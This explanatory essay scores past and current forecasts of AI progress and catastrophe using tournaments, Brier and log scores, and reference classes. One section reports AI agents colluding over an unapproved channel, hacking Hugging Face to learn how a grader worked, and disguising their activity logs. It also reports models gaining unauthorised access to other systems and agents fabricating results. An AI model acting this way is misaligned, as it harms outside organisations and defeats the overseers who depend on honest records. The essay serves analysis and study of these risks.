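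Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and one predicting that current trends would continue. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. Weak evidence suggests that the median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

The simple rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. Scoring warnings over a few quiet years has the same problem. The no-change rule can never predict a new kind of disaster, so scoring worse than it over three years is only weak evidence that someone's warnings are worthless. It is better evidence that people exaggerate how much will change in the short run, as Tetlock had also found.

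### Whether short-range accuracy says anything about long-range risk

The tournament's organisers had hoped to use forecasters' short-range accuracy to judge whose estimates of long-term risks to trust. However, the correlations between short-range accuracy and estimates of the long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

The result can't rule out a modest link. With 169 people, a correlation has to exceed about 0.15 to be significant. Luck also strongly affects anyone's score on 38 questions, and if it accounted for three-quarters of the differences between people's scores, a true correlation of 0.3 would show up as only 0.15. Still, the finding means nobody can currently use these scores to dismiss either the worried or the unworried participants.

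Questions that resolve sooner may also have too little to do with the disagreement. In a follow-up project, the institute brought together 22 people, about 11 on each side of the argument about AI. The worried group put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 25%, and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. They each spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject and looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and might change their minds. On average, they expected the best of these questions to narrow the 25-point gap between the groups by only about one percentage point.

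The sceptics, for example, said they would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1% if an independent evaluator concluded that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. But they gave this only about a 1% chance by 2030, so they expected little change in their estimate. A question that resolves soon is most useful when the two sides give it very different probabilities and agree that the answer would matter.

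The next group of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he has, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1, but if he hasn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to 1. Another question asks how many international health emergencies will each kill at least 10,000 people by then. Both groups expect about two, so the result will be little help in deciding which group to trust.

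### Grading forecasters by what others will say

Questions about extinction will never resolve in a way that lets anyone score the forecasts. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) propose a substitute called reciprocal scoring. An organiser randomly divides skilled forecasters into two teams, and each forecaster predicts the other team's median answer. If the question is the chance of an engineered pandemic within 25 years and the other team's median is 3%, a forecaster who said 3% gets the best score. Forecasters get feedback within days instead of decades.

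The method relies on an argument from game theory. Someone who expects the other team to study the question carefully and answer honestly can best predict its answer by doing the same. If everyone reasons this way, nobody gains by changing strategy, but the same is true if everyone answers 1% out of habit. Karger and colleagues therefore want rules that make collusion and lazy guessing impractical, and they use only forecasters who have already proved accurate.

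On short-range questions, scores for predicting the other team's forecasts are reportedly highly correlated with scores for predicting real events. This is encouraging but not surprising, because the median of a skilled team is usually a good short-range forecast. The correlation is much weaker evidence about questions several decades ahead, because nobody has shown that the median is accurate that far out.

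The main objection is that reciprocal scoring rewards agreement. A forecaster who has good reasons to put a risk at 10% but expects the other team to say 2% has an incentive to answer 2%. Random assignment and rules against collusion don't solve this, because two teams can share a mistaken assumption without communicating.

The mathematical olympiad question shows how reciprocal scoring could go wrong. In 2022, a superforecaster who answered 2.3% would have matched the group's figure and received an excellent reciprocal score, while someone who answered 20% would have received a poor one. When an AI reached gold level in 2025, the 2.3% answer would have received a log score of −3.8 and the 20% answer a much better −1.6. On this question, reciprocal scoring would have spent three years penalising the more accurate forecaster.

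The tournament also measured how well participants predicted one another's views, and those who did this best gave lower estimates of every risk. They may have understood the arguments better. But people often assume that others think as they do, which gives those with estimates near the middle an advantage. If a few participants gave very high estimates, that would raise the average, and people near the middle would fall below it even if they understood the risks no better than anyone else.

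Karger and colleagues call reciprocal scores a silver standard, to be trusted only where they reduce noise or bias, or help to predict real events. They recommend pairing each slow question about the world with a quick one about the other team's forecast. An organiser can protect dissenters by asking for these two answers separately. A forecaster can then say "I think 10%, and the other team will say 2%", earn a good reciprocal score now, and have the 10% on record for any related question that resolves.

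## The record of AI warnings so far

Most well-known AI warnings come from named individuals rather than tournament panels, and they usually combine four claims: AI will become very capable soon, it will deceive people or exceed its instructions, serious harm will follow, and humanity may not survive. A person can be right about one claim and wrong about another, so each needs its own score. Critics often don't score them separately. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, writes that none of the industry's earlier alarms has come true, and lists alongside them two items that were not warnings: Bill Gates's forecast that spam would disappear within two years and Mark Zuckerberg's plans for a virtual world.

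### How fast AI would improve

The founders of AI research expected human-level machines far too soon. The website Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) collects their forecasts. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell said that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39. In 1965 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. The same year I. J. Good, who first described how machines might design ever better machines, thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. In 1967 Marvin Minsky expected the problem of artificial intelligence to be largely solved within a generation.

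If Good meant 51%, his Brier score is 0.26, the same as Graham Allison's for nuclear terrorism. Simon and Minsky expressed no doubt and scored much worse. Most of these predictions were promises rather than warnings, but anyone who had planned around them would have been decades early.

The archive can't supply a hit rate, because "falsified" is its only verdict for a closed prediction. Some of its verdicts are also doubtful. It lists a 1970 forecast by Minsky of human-level intelligence within three to eight years, but Minsky said the magazine that printed it had misquoted him. It counts the writer Vernor Vinge as wrong because in 1993 he predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years. But in the same essay Vinge said he would be surprised if it came after 2030, so his forecast is arguably still open. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said deep learning would outperform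 radiologists within five years. The archive marks him wrong because the number of radiologists has grown, but that number doesn't measure how accurate deep learning is.

A complete list of forecasts is more informative than a selection because it includes the failures. The annual State of AI Report grades every forecast it makes for the following year. Of 69 forecasts made from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. However, its editors grade their own forecasts and look only a year ahead.

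The most closely watched recent forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025. It describes how AI could take over AI research during 2027 and quickly become superintelligent, meaning far better than people at almost everything. Many readers took 2027 as the predicted date, but the forecasters later explained that it was their most likely year and that their median dates were somewhat later.

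The AI Futures Project graded its own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). It concluded that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as predicted, while most descriptive predictions were on schedule. The table gives four examples.

| Item | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
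| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company reaches a value of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading US company's head start over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The 65% depends on how the graders weighted the predictions. Averaging the 15 individual forecasts gives 75%, because seven of them concern computing power, which grew mostly as predicted. The grade for coding ability depends on the baseline. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures the longest programming tasks, in human working time, that AI can complete reliably. Progress on this measure was 66% as fast as in the forecasters' published graph, but 104% as fast as their model implied, because the graph contained an error. A strict grader should use the published graph, since that is what readers saw. Even so, a reader who relied on the scenario for 2025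 would have been a few months early, compared with decades for someone who relied on Simon.

The group's dates have since moved later and then earlier. In December 2025, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its earlier model had. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) had also shifted towards later dates. By April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had moved Kokotajlo's median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028.

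Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) made a larger revision in November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this as an AI system that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Their main reason is METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, with AI accounting for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. They calculate that AI alone has sped up progress 1.7-fold, which is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

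Less than three months earlier, a speed-up that large had less than a 4% chance under even the group's most aggressive model. That implies a log score below −3.2, which is a bad miss. This time, forecasters known for alarming dates had expected too little. The miss may be smaller than it looks, because they picked the 1.7 threshold after seeing METR's estimate, and METR would not be surprised if the true acceleration were anywhere from 1.3-fold to 3-fold. If it were 1.3-fold, AI would account for a speed-up of only about 1.2-fold.

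The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. If Lifland and colleagues mean 60% and Mowshowitz means 45%, the outcome will favour one forecast over the other by a likelihood ratio of less than 1.4 to 1, whether or not such a researcher appears that year.

People who doubted AI also have a record. In a November 2024 talk, the writer Ed Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" and said that large technology firms were pushing AI because they no longer knew how to grow. Luu, in *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*, compares these claims with the companies' accounts. In 2025 revenue rose 22% at Meta, 15% at Google's parent company and 17% at Microsoft, and all three grew faster in the first half of 2026. Zitron's description of the companies in 2024 was therefore false, though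 a defender could argue that Meta may yet die, since he gave no deadline. Luu adds that Zitron's evidence of Meta's decline was apparently an outside firm's estimate of Facebook's users, and that Meta's own figures show no sustained fall.

Zitron's claim was about business, so its failure is little evidence of how capable AI will become. Other sceptics' forecasts are more relevant. *My AI Predictions for 2027*, a critic's response to *AI 2027*, predicts that by the end of 2027 AI will still not be meaningfully improving itself and nothing particularly scary will have happened. METR's estimate makes the first prediction doubtful, and "particularly scary" is too vague to grade. Jones wrote in October 2026 that there was no evidence of AI improving itself, but a month later Lifland and colleagues were discussing METR's estimate.

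Forecasters without a strong position on AI have erred in both directions too. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses a survey in which, according to AI Futures Project, respondents expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025. The best score was 81%. The respondents also underestimated the leading AI companies' combined revenue by about half. Superforecasters and experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament both expected slower progress on AI benchmarks than occurred.

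### Deception, gamed tests and unauthorised actions

Warnings about how AI systems would misbehave have held up better than most of the predicted dates. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah, Paul Christiano and others, described systems that fake the result they are rewarded for, such as a cleaning robot that is rewarded when it sees no mess and so disables its own vision. *AI 2027* predicted that by late 2025 a leading model would often flatter researchers and, in a few rigged demonstrations, try to get a better rating by hiding evidence that it had failed a task.

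In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of AI agents, which are models that carry out computer tasks by themselves. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated from one another communicated through a message board OpenAI had not approved. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models.

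Many of the agents on the board had mistakenly been given impossible tasks and looked for a way to pass anyway. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated grader worked. They also researched how to disguise their activity records, because they believed the grader would read them. About 7% of the records METR evaluated contained such disguises, all on a small scale. METR's three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on often unreliable AI tools to read the material, so the percentages are rougher than the main findings.

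Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the models' behaviour in such incidents partly to motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The company had described both faults in earlier safety reports on its models, but had not made sure that the tests were cut off from the internet.

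Such events were on record before July. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had documented 44 incidents by May 2026 in which agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Some agents had fabricated results or tried to hide what they had done.

The general warnings were right that AI systems would game tests, hide what they had done and exceed their authority. They get no credit for timing or calibration, because hardly any gave a frequency or a date. The older warnings deserve more credit, since Amodei and colleagues wrote before anyone had built agents like these. *AI 2027* was largely extending a trend, because researchers had already seen models cheat on tests by the time it was published in April 2025.

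Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, had warned for years about dangers like the July attack, but she did not foresee what it would look like. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, she lists five things she had wrong when the investigation began. She had imagined a few agents breaking out separately, leaving each other the occasional note and stealing answers. She did not expect agents to risk failing their own tasks so that the group could learn something, or to put so much effort into falsifying their records.

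*AI 2027* describes many copies of an AI secretly working together against its developer, but only in the autumn of 2027 and with the aim of controlling its successor, whereas the agents of July 2026 were mostly trying to get a passing grade. The scenario was arguably too reassuring about 2025. It predicted that ordinary use would produce no more spontaneous incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, such as a chatbot telling a user to die. In July 2025 the chatbot Grok called itself MechaHitler. Users' prompts were partly responsible, and AI Futures Project lists the incident only as a possible counterexample.

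According to the technology newsletter Platformer, several of the scenarios that Cotra and Helen Toner warned about three years earlier, when Toner was on OpenAI's board, have become real. This counts in their favour, but a score would also have to include the scenarios that have not become real.

These incidents are precursors, like the eroded O-rings on the Space Shuttle, but it is hard to say how close they came to disaster. Cotra writes that the attack "feels like it's more than 50% of the way" to an AI takeover, which is an impression rather than a calculated probability. Calculating one as nuclear analysts do would require estimates of how likely agents were to hide from human investigators, survive attempts to remove them and gain control of a company, and nobody has failure rates for any of these steps.

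The number of harmless runs also matters. Anthropic found its first three incidents by searching about 141,000 records of tests in which it thought Claude might have had internet access, a rate of about 1 in 47,000. That search missed a group of records that contained the fourth. A wider scan of 481 million records found nothing else as serious, though in most of them Claude probably had no way to reach outside systems. The same outside partner built the tests that produced all four incidents, so they are closer to one safety failure than to four.

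In late August 2026, Cotra judged that within six months, by the end of February 2027, frontier agents would likely be capable of setting up a "rogue deployment", a hidden group of agents that keeps running inside an AI company without permission. Because she predicted a capability and not an event, the absence of a rogue deployment by that date would not show that she was wrong. Scoring her forecast would require testing whether agents could set one up.

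### Serious harm by a date

In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because people might use it to write fake news, impersonate others or produce spam. It released the full model that November, saying that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. OpenAI had given no probability or deadline, and people have since used stronger models for all of these purposes, though many remember the warning as a false alarm. The warning was right about the kinds of misuse but at least premature about GPT-2. The precaution delayed a research release by only nine months, so even a small risk could have justified it.

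Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the work on *AI 2027*, made a similar mistake about propaganda. In *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year forecast published in 2021, he predicted that AI would make propaganda much more powerful. Second Thoughts quotes one of the *AI 2027* forecasters acknowledging that AI propaganda "hasn't been as effective as feared". However, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says a reader who missed the date could take the 2021 forecast for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the following four years. Astral Codex Ten is the blog of Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo.

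The best-known dispute over a warner's record concerns Eliezer Yudkowsky, who did more than almost anyone to popularise the idea that AI could destroy humanity. By 2022 he thought this virtually certain. Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, argues that his earlier forecasts give little reason to trust that figure more than other researchers' estimates. Two of them clearly failed:

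- By 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology powerful enough to destroy the planet "no later than 2010", with human extinction as the default result.
- In 2001 he expected his own small team's AI to surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010.

Garfinkel's other examples are harder to grade. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky imagined a small team with modest computers finding a few key insights, after which their AI would rewrite itself. He thought it at least plausible that economic output could then grow by a factor of 10^20 in little more than a week. Hanson put more weight on computing power and accumulated knowledge. Progress since then has required enormous amounts of computing and data, which counts against Yudkowsky's picture. METR's estimate gives some support to his idea that AI would speed up its own development,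 but this is happening at some of the world's richest companies rather than in a small team.

Garfinkel calls his examples cherry-picked and says a complete review would look better for Yudkowsky. He later explained that he chose the first examples that came to mind. He would now either properly defend his claim about how far to trust Yudkowsky or drop it, and might remove one example about the mathematics of rational choice. He still believes the record shows a bias towards dramatic, overconfident predictions. One defence in the comments of the post's reliance on old statements is that only old forecasts have had time to fail clearly. This is true, but it also means that Yudkowsky's clearest failures date from his youth.

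The AI researcher Richard Ngo replied that a mixed record is "the price of entry" for anyone who breaks new ground, and that people without one have mostly made no big claims. He argued that a thinker like Yudkowsky is most useful for showing which ideas to take seriously, and that the effective altruism community's strong shift towards Yudkowsky's views over the previous decade is better evidence than anything on Garfinkel's list. Garfinkel answered that being unusually original is different from giving unusually reliable probabilities. He has the better argument on that narrower question. Yudkowsky twice forecast radical change within about a decade and was wrong both times, and no comparable success appears in the exchange. But he was very young when he made those forecasts, so they are little evidence about the probability he gave more than twenty years later.

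### Extinction

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, agreed and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. His colleague Samuel Marks said extinction or something similarly bad could happen "in the next few years". Axios reported all three statements in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) and called such warnings "impossible to validate or appraise".

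That is true of Coxon's and Marks's statements, which are only about what "could" happen. Hubinger gave an event, a probability and a deadline of September 2036. But "more than 10%" covers both 11% and 90%, so a scorer has to read it leniently as 10%. If humanity is still here at that deadline, the outcome will favour a 1% forecast over Hubinger's by only 1.1 to 1.

Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists other figures. Geoffrey Hinton has estimated a 10% to 20% chance that AI causes human extinction, and Elon Musk has put the risk as high as 20%. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". As quoted, none of these estimates has a deadline, and Amodei's does not define the event. Axios adds that inside AI companies, 10% can be shorthand for great uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. If so, it is a mistake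 to treat the figure as the result of a calculation.

In November 2026 Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, made a forecast that people can check within a year. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, quotes him as seeing "maybe 20%" that misaligned AI will stop people from living normally in that time. This includes death, enslavement and collateral damage such as major wars. In many of these cases there would be survivors to score him. If life goes on as normal until November 2027, his log score will be −0.22, and the outcome will favour someone who said 1% over Shlegeris by about 1.2 to 1. If the disaster happens, it will favour Shlegeris by 20 to 1. A war could be hard to score, because people could argue for years over whether AI had started it.

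According to Mowshowitz, Paul Christiano also sees a potential AI takeover within 6 to 12 months, which means by November 2027. Like Coxon's, this warning has a deadline but no stated probability.

Someone who forecasts extinction can stake money on it if the other side pays first. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by the start of 2030. The world's survival until then would be weak evidence about the risk.

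### The claims side by side

The table lists the statements that are easiest to compare. The last column shows how confidently a scorer can grade each one now, or will be able to at its deadline.

| Claim | Made | Deadline | Outcome by December 2026 | Confidence in the grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A computer will be world chess champion (Simon and Newell) | 1958 | 1968 | Wrong; it happened in 1997 | High |
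| An ultraintelligent machine is more likely than not (Good) | 1965 | 2000 | Did not happen | High, but weak evidence against a forecast near 50% |
| Nanotechnology will arrive and by default kill everyone (Yudkowsky) | 1999 | 2010 | Wrong | High for the date |
| AI will game the measures that people reward (Amodei and colleagues) | 2016 | None | Happened, on a large scale in 2026 | High for the event; timing can't be graded |
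| People could misuse GPT-2 (OpenAI) | 2019 | None | No strong evidence of misuse after nine months | Low |
| Meta is dying (Zitron) | 2024 | None | Revenue rose 22% in 2025 | Medium |
| AI progress in 2025 (*AI 2027*) | April 2025 | End of 2025 | About two-thirds of the predicted speed | Medium, because the forecasters graded themselves |
| Agents will be capable of a rogue deployment (Cotra) | August 2026 | February 2027 | Open | Low without a test |
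| A superhuman AI researcher is likely (Lifland and colleagues) | November 2026 | End of 2027 | Open | Medium; void if developers slow down |
| 20% chance that AI disrupts normal life (Shlegeris) | November 2026 | November 2027 | Open | Medium |
| More than 10% chance that AI kills everyone (Hubinger) | September 2026 | September 2036 | Open | High if it doesn't happen; nobody could grade it otherwise |

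These eleven statements are not a fair sample, so they can't be used to calculate a hit rate. The table includes the 2016 paper because its warning matched what happened later. A fair test would also grade the four other problems the paper named, including robots that do damage while exploring, and the predictions in other safety papers from that year. Choosing the paper with the 2026 incidents in mind may make warnings about behaviour look better than they were. Forecasts of capability may look worse than they were, because the table includes famous failures from the 1950s and 1960s and nobody keeps a comparable list of cautious predictions from that period.

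Deadlines introduce another bias. If no disaster happens, the boldest short-term warnings will be the first to fail, and Shlegeris's will enter the table as a false alarm almost nine years before anyone can grade Hubinger. People who offer reassurance seldom give a date, so they rarely appear in such a table.

The warnings are also not independent. Lifland and colleagues drew on METR's estimate for their new date, and Shlegeris was responding to their forecast when he gave his own. If METR has overestimated how much AI speeds up research, both forecasts may be wrong for the same reason.

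## How much weight past warnings should carry for AI

One argument for discounting today's warnings about AI is that many earlier predictions of the end of the world were wrong. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) lists nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming among the things predicted to destroy civilisation, with AI as the latest. In *The doomers were right*, algon33 says that the AI researcher Yann LeCun has compared fears about AI to old fears about coffee.

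### The argument as a Bayesian calculation

Suppose 100 of 10,000 possible dangers are real, so each starts with a 1% chance of being real. If people warn about 90% of the real dangers and 10% of the unreal ones, they give 90 correct warnings and 990 false alarms. A danger they warn about then has an 8.3% chance (90 in 1,080) of being real. If they instead warn about half of the unreal dangers, they raise 4,950 false alarms, and the chance falls to 1.8%.

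Even in the first case, 92% of warnings are false alarms, yet a warning makes the danger eight times as probable. Warnings can therefore be useful despite a long list of false alarms. Their usefulness depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times likelier a warning is when the danger is real than when it isn't. The ratio is 9 in the first case and 1.8 in the second. It can't be calculated from a list of false alarms alone, because the same 990 false alarms could come from 9,900 unreal dangers or from 1,980.

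An uninformative warning has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it leaves a prior probability of 1% unchanged. The probability would fall below 1% only if people were more likely to warn about an unreal danger than a real one. Past failed predictions of catastrophe can therefore justify ignoring a new warning, but not treating it as evidence of safety.

The result also depends on the starting probability. With a likelihood ratio of 9, a prior of 0.1% rises to 0.9%, and a prior of 10% rises to 50%. The absence of past catastrophes is a reason to start low, but even without an anthropic shadow it is a weak reason, because the technology is so new.

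### Which past warnings to compare

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach observed in 1949 that an event fits into many reference classes, which give it different probabilities (quoted in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, 2026). The table uses invented shares to show how much this can matter for AI.

| Kind of warning | Real dangers that draw one | Unreal dangers that draw one | Likelihood ratio | A 1% prior becomes |
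|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religious prophecy | 50% | 50% | 1 | 1% |
| Technology scare | 90% | 50% | 1.8 | 1.8% |
| Warning by a field's leading researchers | 90% | 10% | 9 | 8.3% |

The psychologist Steven Pinker treats Hebrew prophets and the millennium bug as part of one tradition. *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker’s Chapter “Existential Threats”* replies that religious and scientific warnings rest on entirely different grounds. This is a good reason to exclude the prophets, who would have announced the end whatever the evidence. It doesn't show that scientists are much more likely to give a warning when the danger is real than when it isn't, and Paul Ehrlich, who predicted mass starvation in the 1970s, was a biologist.

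In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff (2023) counted past inventions that people might reasonably have feared would cause extinction, none of which did. Starting from a standard neutral prior, he estimates the chance that the next such invention causes extinction as 1/(2*n* + 2), where *n* is the number of harmless ones. A broad definition gives about 80 inventions and an estimate of 0.6%, while a narrow one gives about seven and an estimate of 6%. A list of seven rules out very little, because even if each invention had had a 48% chance of ending humanity, there would be a 1% chance that all of them turned out harmless.

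Other reference classes give very different estimates. Over fifty years, known extinction threats such as asteroids and supernovas suggest an average risk of 0.005%, and the fate of species that met a more intelligent newcomer suggests 7%. Freitas-Groff's overall range for extinction by 2070 is 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. Critics call this "reference-class tennis" because each side can choose the class it prefers. He replies that the exercise at least shows which comparison someone needs to reach a high or low number.

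Warnings by a field's own researchers are the closest match to warnings about AI, but there are few of them and their record is mixed. Chemists were right about ozone. The biologists who called for a pause in some gene-splicing experiments in 1974 seem to have worried too much, though they also adopted safety rules. A fair comparison must also include the researchers who aren't worried, and AI experts are divided. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that a survey by Field, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), found two camps, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and one that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. Experts could easily split this way over a danger that isn't real, so a ratio of 9 is probably too high.

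### People who have warned before

When a danger grows with the dose of a drug, or with the power of AI, a sensible person will start warning before it arrives. In *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, Scott Alexander answers the complaint that the same people keep crying wolf with the example of a doctor who warns a patient that 100 mg of an experimental drug may be unsafe. The patient survives 100 mg, then 250 mg, then 500 mg, laughing at the doctor's repeated warnings, and dies at 1,000 mg.

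When a catastrophe someone warned about doesn't happen, how much trust they lose should depend on the probability they stated. If three such catastrophes don't happen, that is hardly any reason to doubt someone who gave each a 2% chance, but a very strong reason to doubt someone who gave each a 90% chance.

The AI security researcher Nicholas Carlini once argued on Google's behalf that OpenAI's caution about GPT-2 was unreasonable. In *Machines of ruthless efficiency*, he now says he was right for the wrong reasons, because GPT-2 was harmless only because it wasn't capable enough to do harm. Its safety was indeed little evidence about the safety of stronger models. But people who never attach a probability to their warnings can use this defence however many times those warnings fail to come true.

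### Whether extinction probabilities can guide policy

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimates of the risk of extinction from AI are guesses, and that governments should not restrict people's freedom because of them. They say forecasters have only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. The first is to count similar events, but there are none for extinction by AI. The second is to use a theory, as astronomers do when they extrapolate from thousands of small asteroid impacts, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI. The third is to rely on judgement, and judgements differ widely. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, and a quarter of the experts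 said 12% or more.

Narayanan and Kapoor add that no track record could settle the matter, because overestimates of tiny risks are "simply empirically undetectable". They imagine one forecaster who always states the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. They calculate that it would take about 100 million forecasts to show reliably, using the log score, that the first is better.

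That figure is so high partly because Narayanan and Kapoor give the two forecasters different questions. With the same questions for both, about 100,000 would be enough, and only the 1,000 or so with risks below 1% would matter. If a forecaster always says 1% when the true risk is one in a million, about 300 independent cases in which the event doesn't happen provide evidence of 20 to 1 against the forecaster. Scorers can therefore detect exaggeration in principle, but nobody has 300 resolved questions that resemble extinction by AI, so in this case Narayanan and Kapoor are right in practice.

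They are less convincing when they say that the log score encourages uncertain forecasters to report the high end of their range. As they acknowledge in a note, the score rewards reporting the average. Someone who gives 0.1% and 10% equal weight should report about 5%, which is also the right figure for a break-even calculation. They also advised trusting superforecasters over AI experts. On the tournament questions that have resolved since, the two groups were about equally accurate overall, and the experts did better on AI.

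Molly Hickman, of the forecasting platform Metaculus, argues in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* that words like "negligible" are vague forecasts. She imagines a sceptic who puts the chance of extinction at one in a million and the chance of an AI-enabled cyberattack shutting down the US power grid at 1%. After such an attack, the sceptic raises the extinction estimate to one in a thousand. These numbers are inconsistent, because an event with a 1% chance can make a later disaster at most 100 times as probable, which here means one in 10,000. The inconsistency supports her argument, because nobody could have found it if the sceptic had only said "negligible".

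The dispute matters only for some policies. On either group's median estimate, a measure that breaks even at a 0.1% risk is worthwhile and one that breaks even at 10% is not. Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. Their objection is strongest against costly measures that break even at around 1%.

Defenders of the warnings say that even a tiny probability justifies action. If a life is worth $1 million, eight billion deaths would be a loss of $8,000 trillion, and eliminating a one-in-a-million risk of that loss would be worth $8 billion. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite stake makes any probability sufficient.

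The reasoning works only if the measure reduces the risk, and Narayanan and Kapoor think that restricting AI development would increase it. If a measure could either prevent extinction or cause it, the potential loss is enormous either way, so the decision depends on which effect is more likely. A small probability of catastrophe therefore justifies cutting dangerous tests off from the internet more easily than it justifies banning a technology. But the claim that restrictions would backfire is also a forecast, and Narayanan and Kapoor give no number for it.

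### Scenarios as design documents

Ben Recht, who teaches a graduate seminar on forecasting, thinks AI forecasters deserve little credit even when they are right. In *The Doom Franchise*, Recht (2026) argues that scenarios like *AI 2027* come from conversations with engineers and speeches by executives, and describe what companies are already spending trillions of dollars to build. "They are design documents, not forecasts," he writes. With enough money, engineers can make a plan come true, so its success doesn't show that anyone foresaw the future. He also compares the scenarios to *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 book whose computer model made warnings like Ehrlich's seem scientifically rigorous.

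*SE Gyges response to AI 2027* includes the *AI 2027* forecasters' statement that they hope their scenario does not come true, and a reminder that Kokotajlo left OpenAI over safety. Gyges replies that someone who leaves a company over one disagreement may keep most of its other assumptions. This is plausible, so Kokotajlo's agreement with AI companies about how fast AI will improve is weak independent support for their view.

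Recht gives a good reason to discount predictions of what companies are trying to build. His argument doesn't apply to things that no company wanted, such as OpenAI's agents attacking Hugging Face. Plans can also fall behind schedule, and AI progress in 2025 was slower than *AI 2027* predicted. Someone deciding how to prepare cares more about what will happen than about who deserves credit for predicting it, and a plan with trillions of dollars behind it is a good reason to expect the product.

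Recht goes further, saying the companies want to build a machine god that will rule the Earth, either by killing people or by making them pets. He gives no evidence that they want to kill people. But if progress depends on what companies choose to fund, governments can change it, and a forecaster should say whether the forecast assumes governments won't.

### Warnings as advertising

Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) argues that insiders who warn of extinction are really saying that their work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented investment. *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026) makes a similar case. Investors don't seem frightened, and *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (Peck, 2026) calls the prospect of apocalypse "surprisingly bullish". Evan Hubinger's warning came weeks before a share sale that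 could value Anthropic at $2 trillion, according to Axios.

Companies may also want to distract politicians. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, points out that lawmakers were discussing discrimination and deepfakes in 2023, when talk of extinction spread. Some published accounts also make models look more independent than they were. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why do we tell ourselves scary stories about AI* (2026), OpenAI told a widely repeated story about GPT-4 without mentioning people's prompts and interventions.

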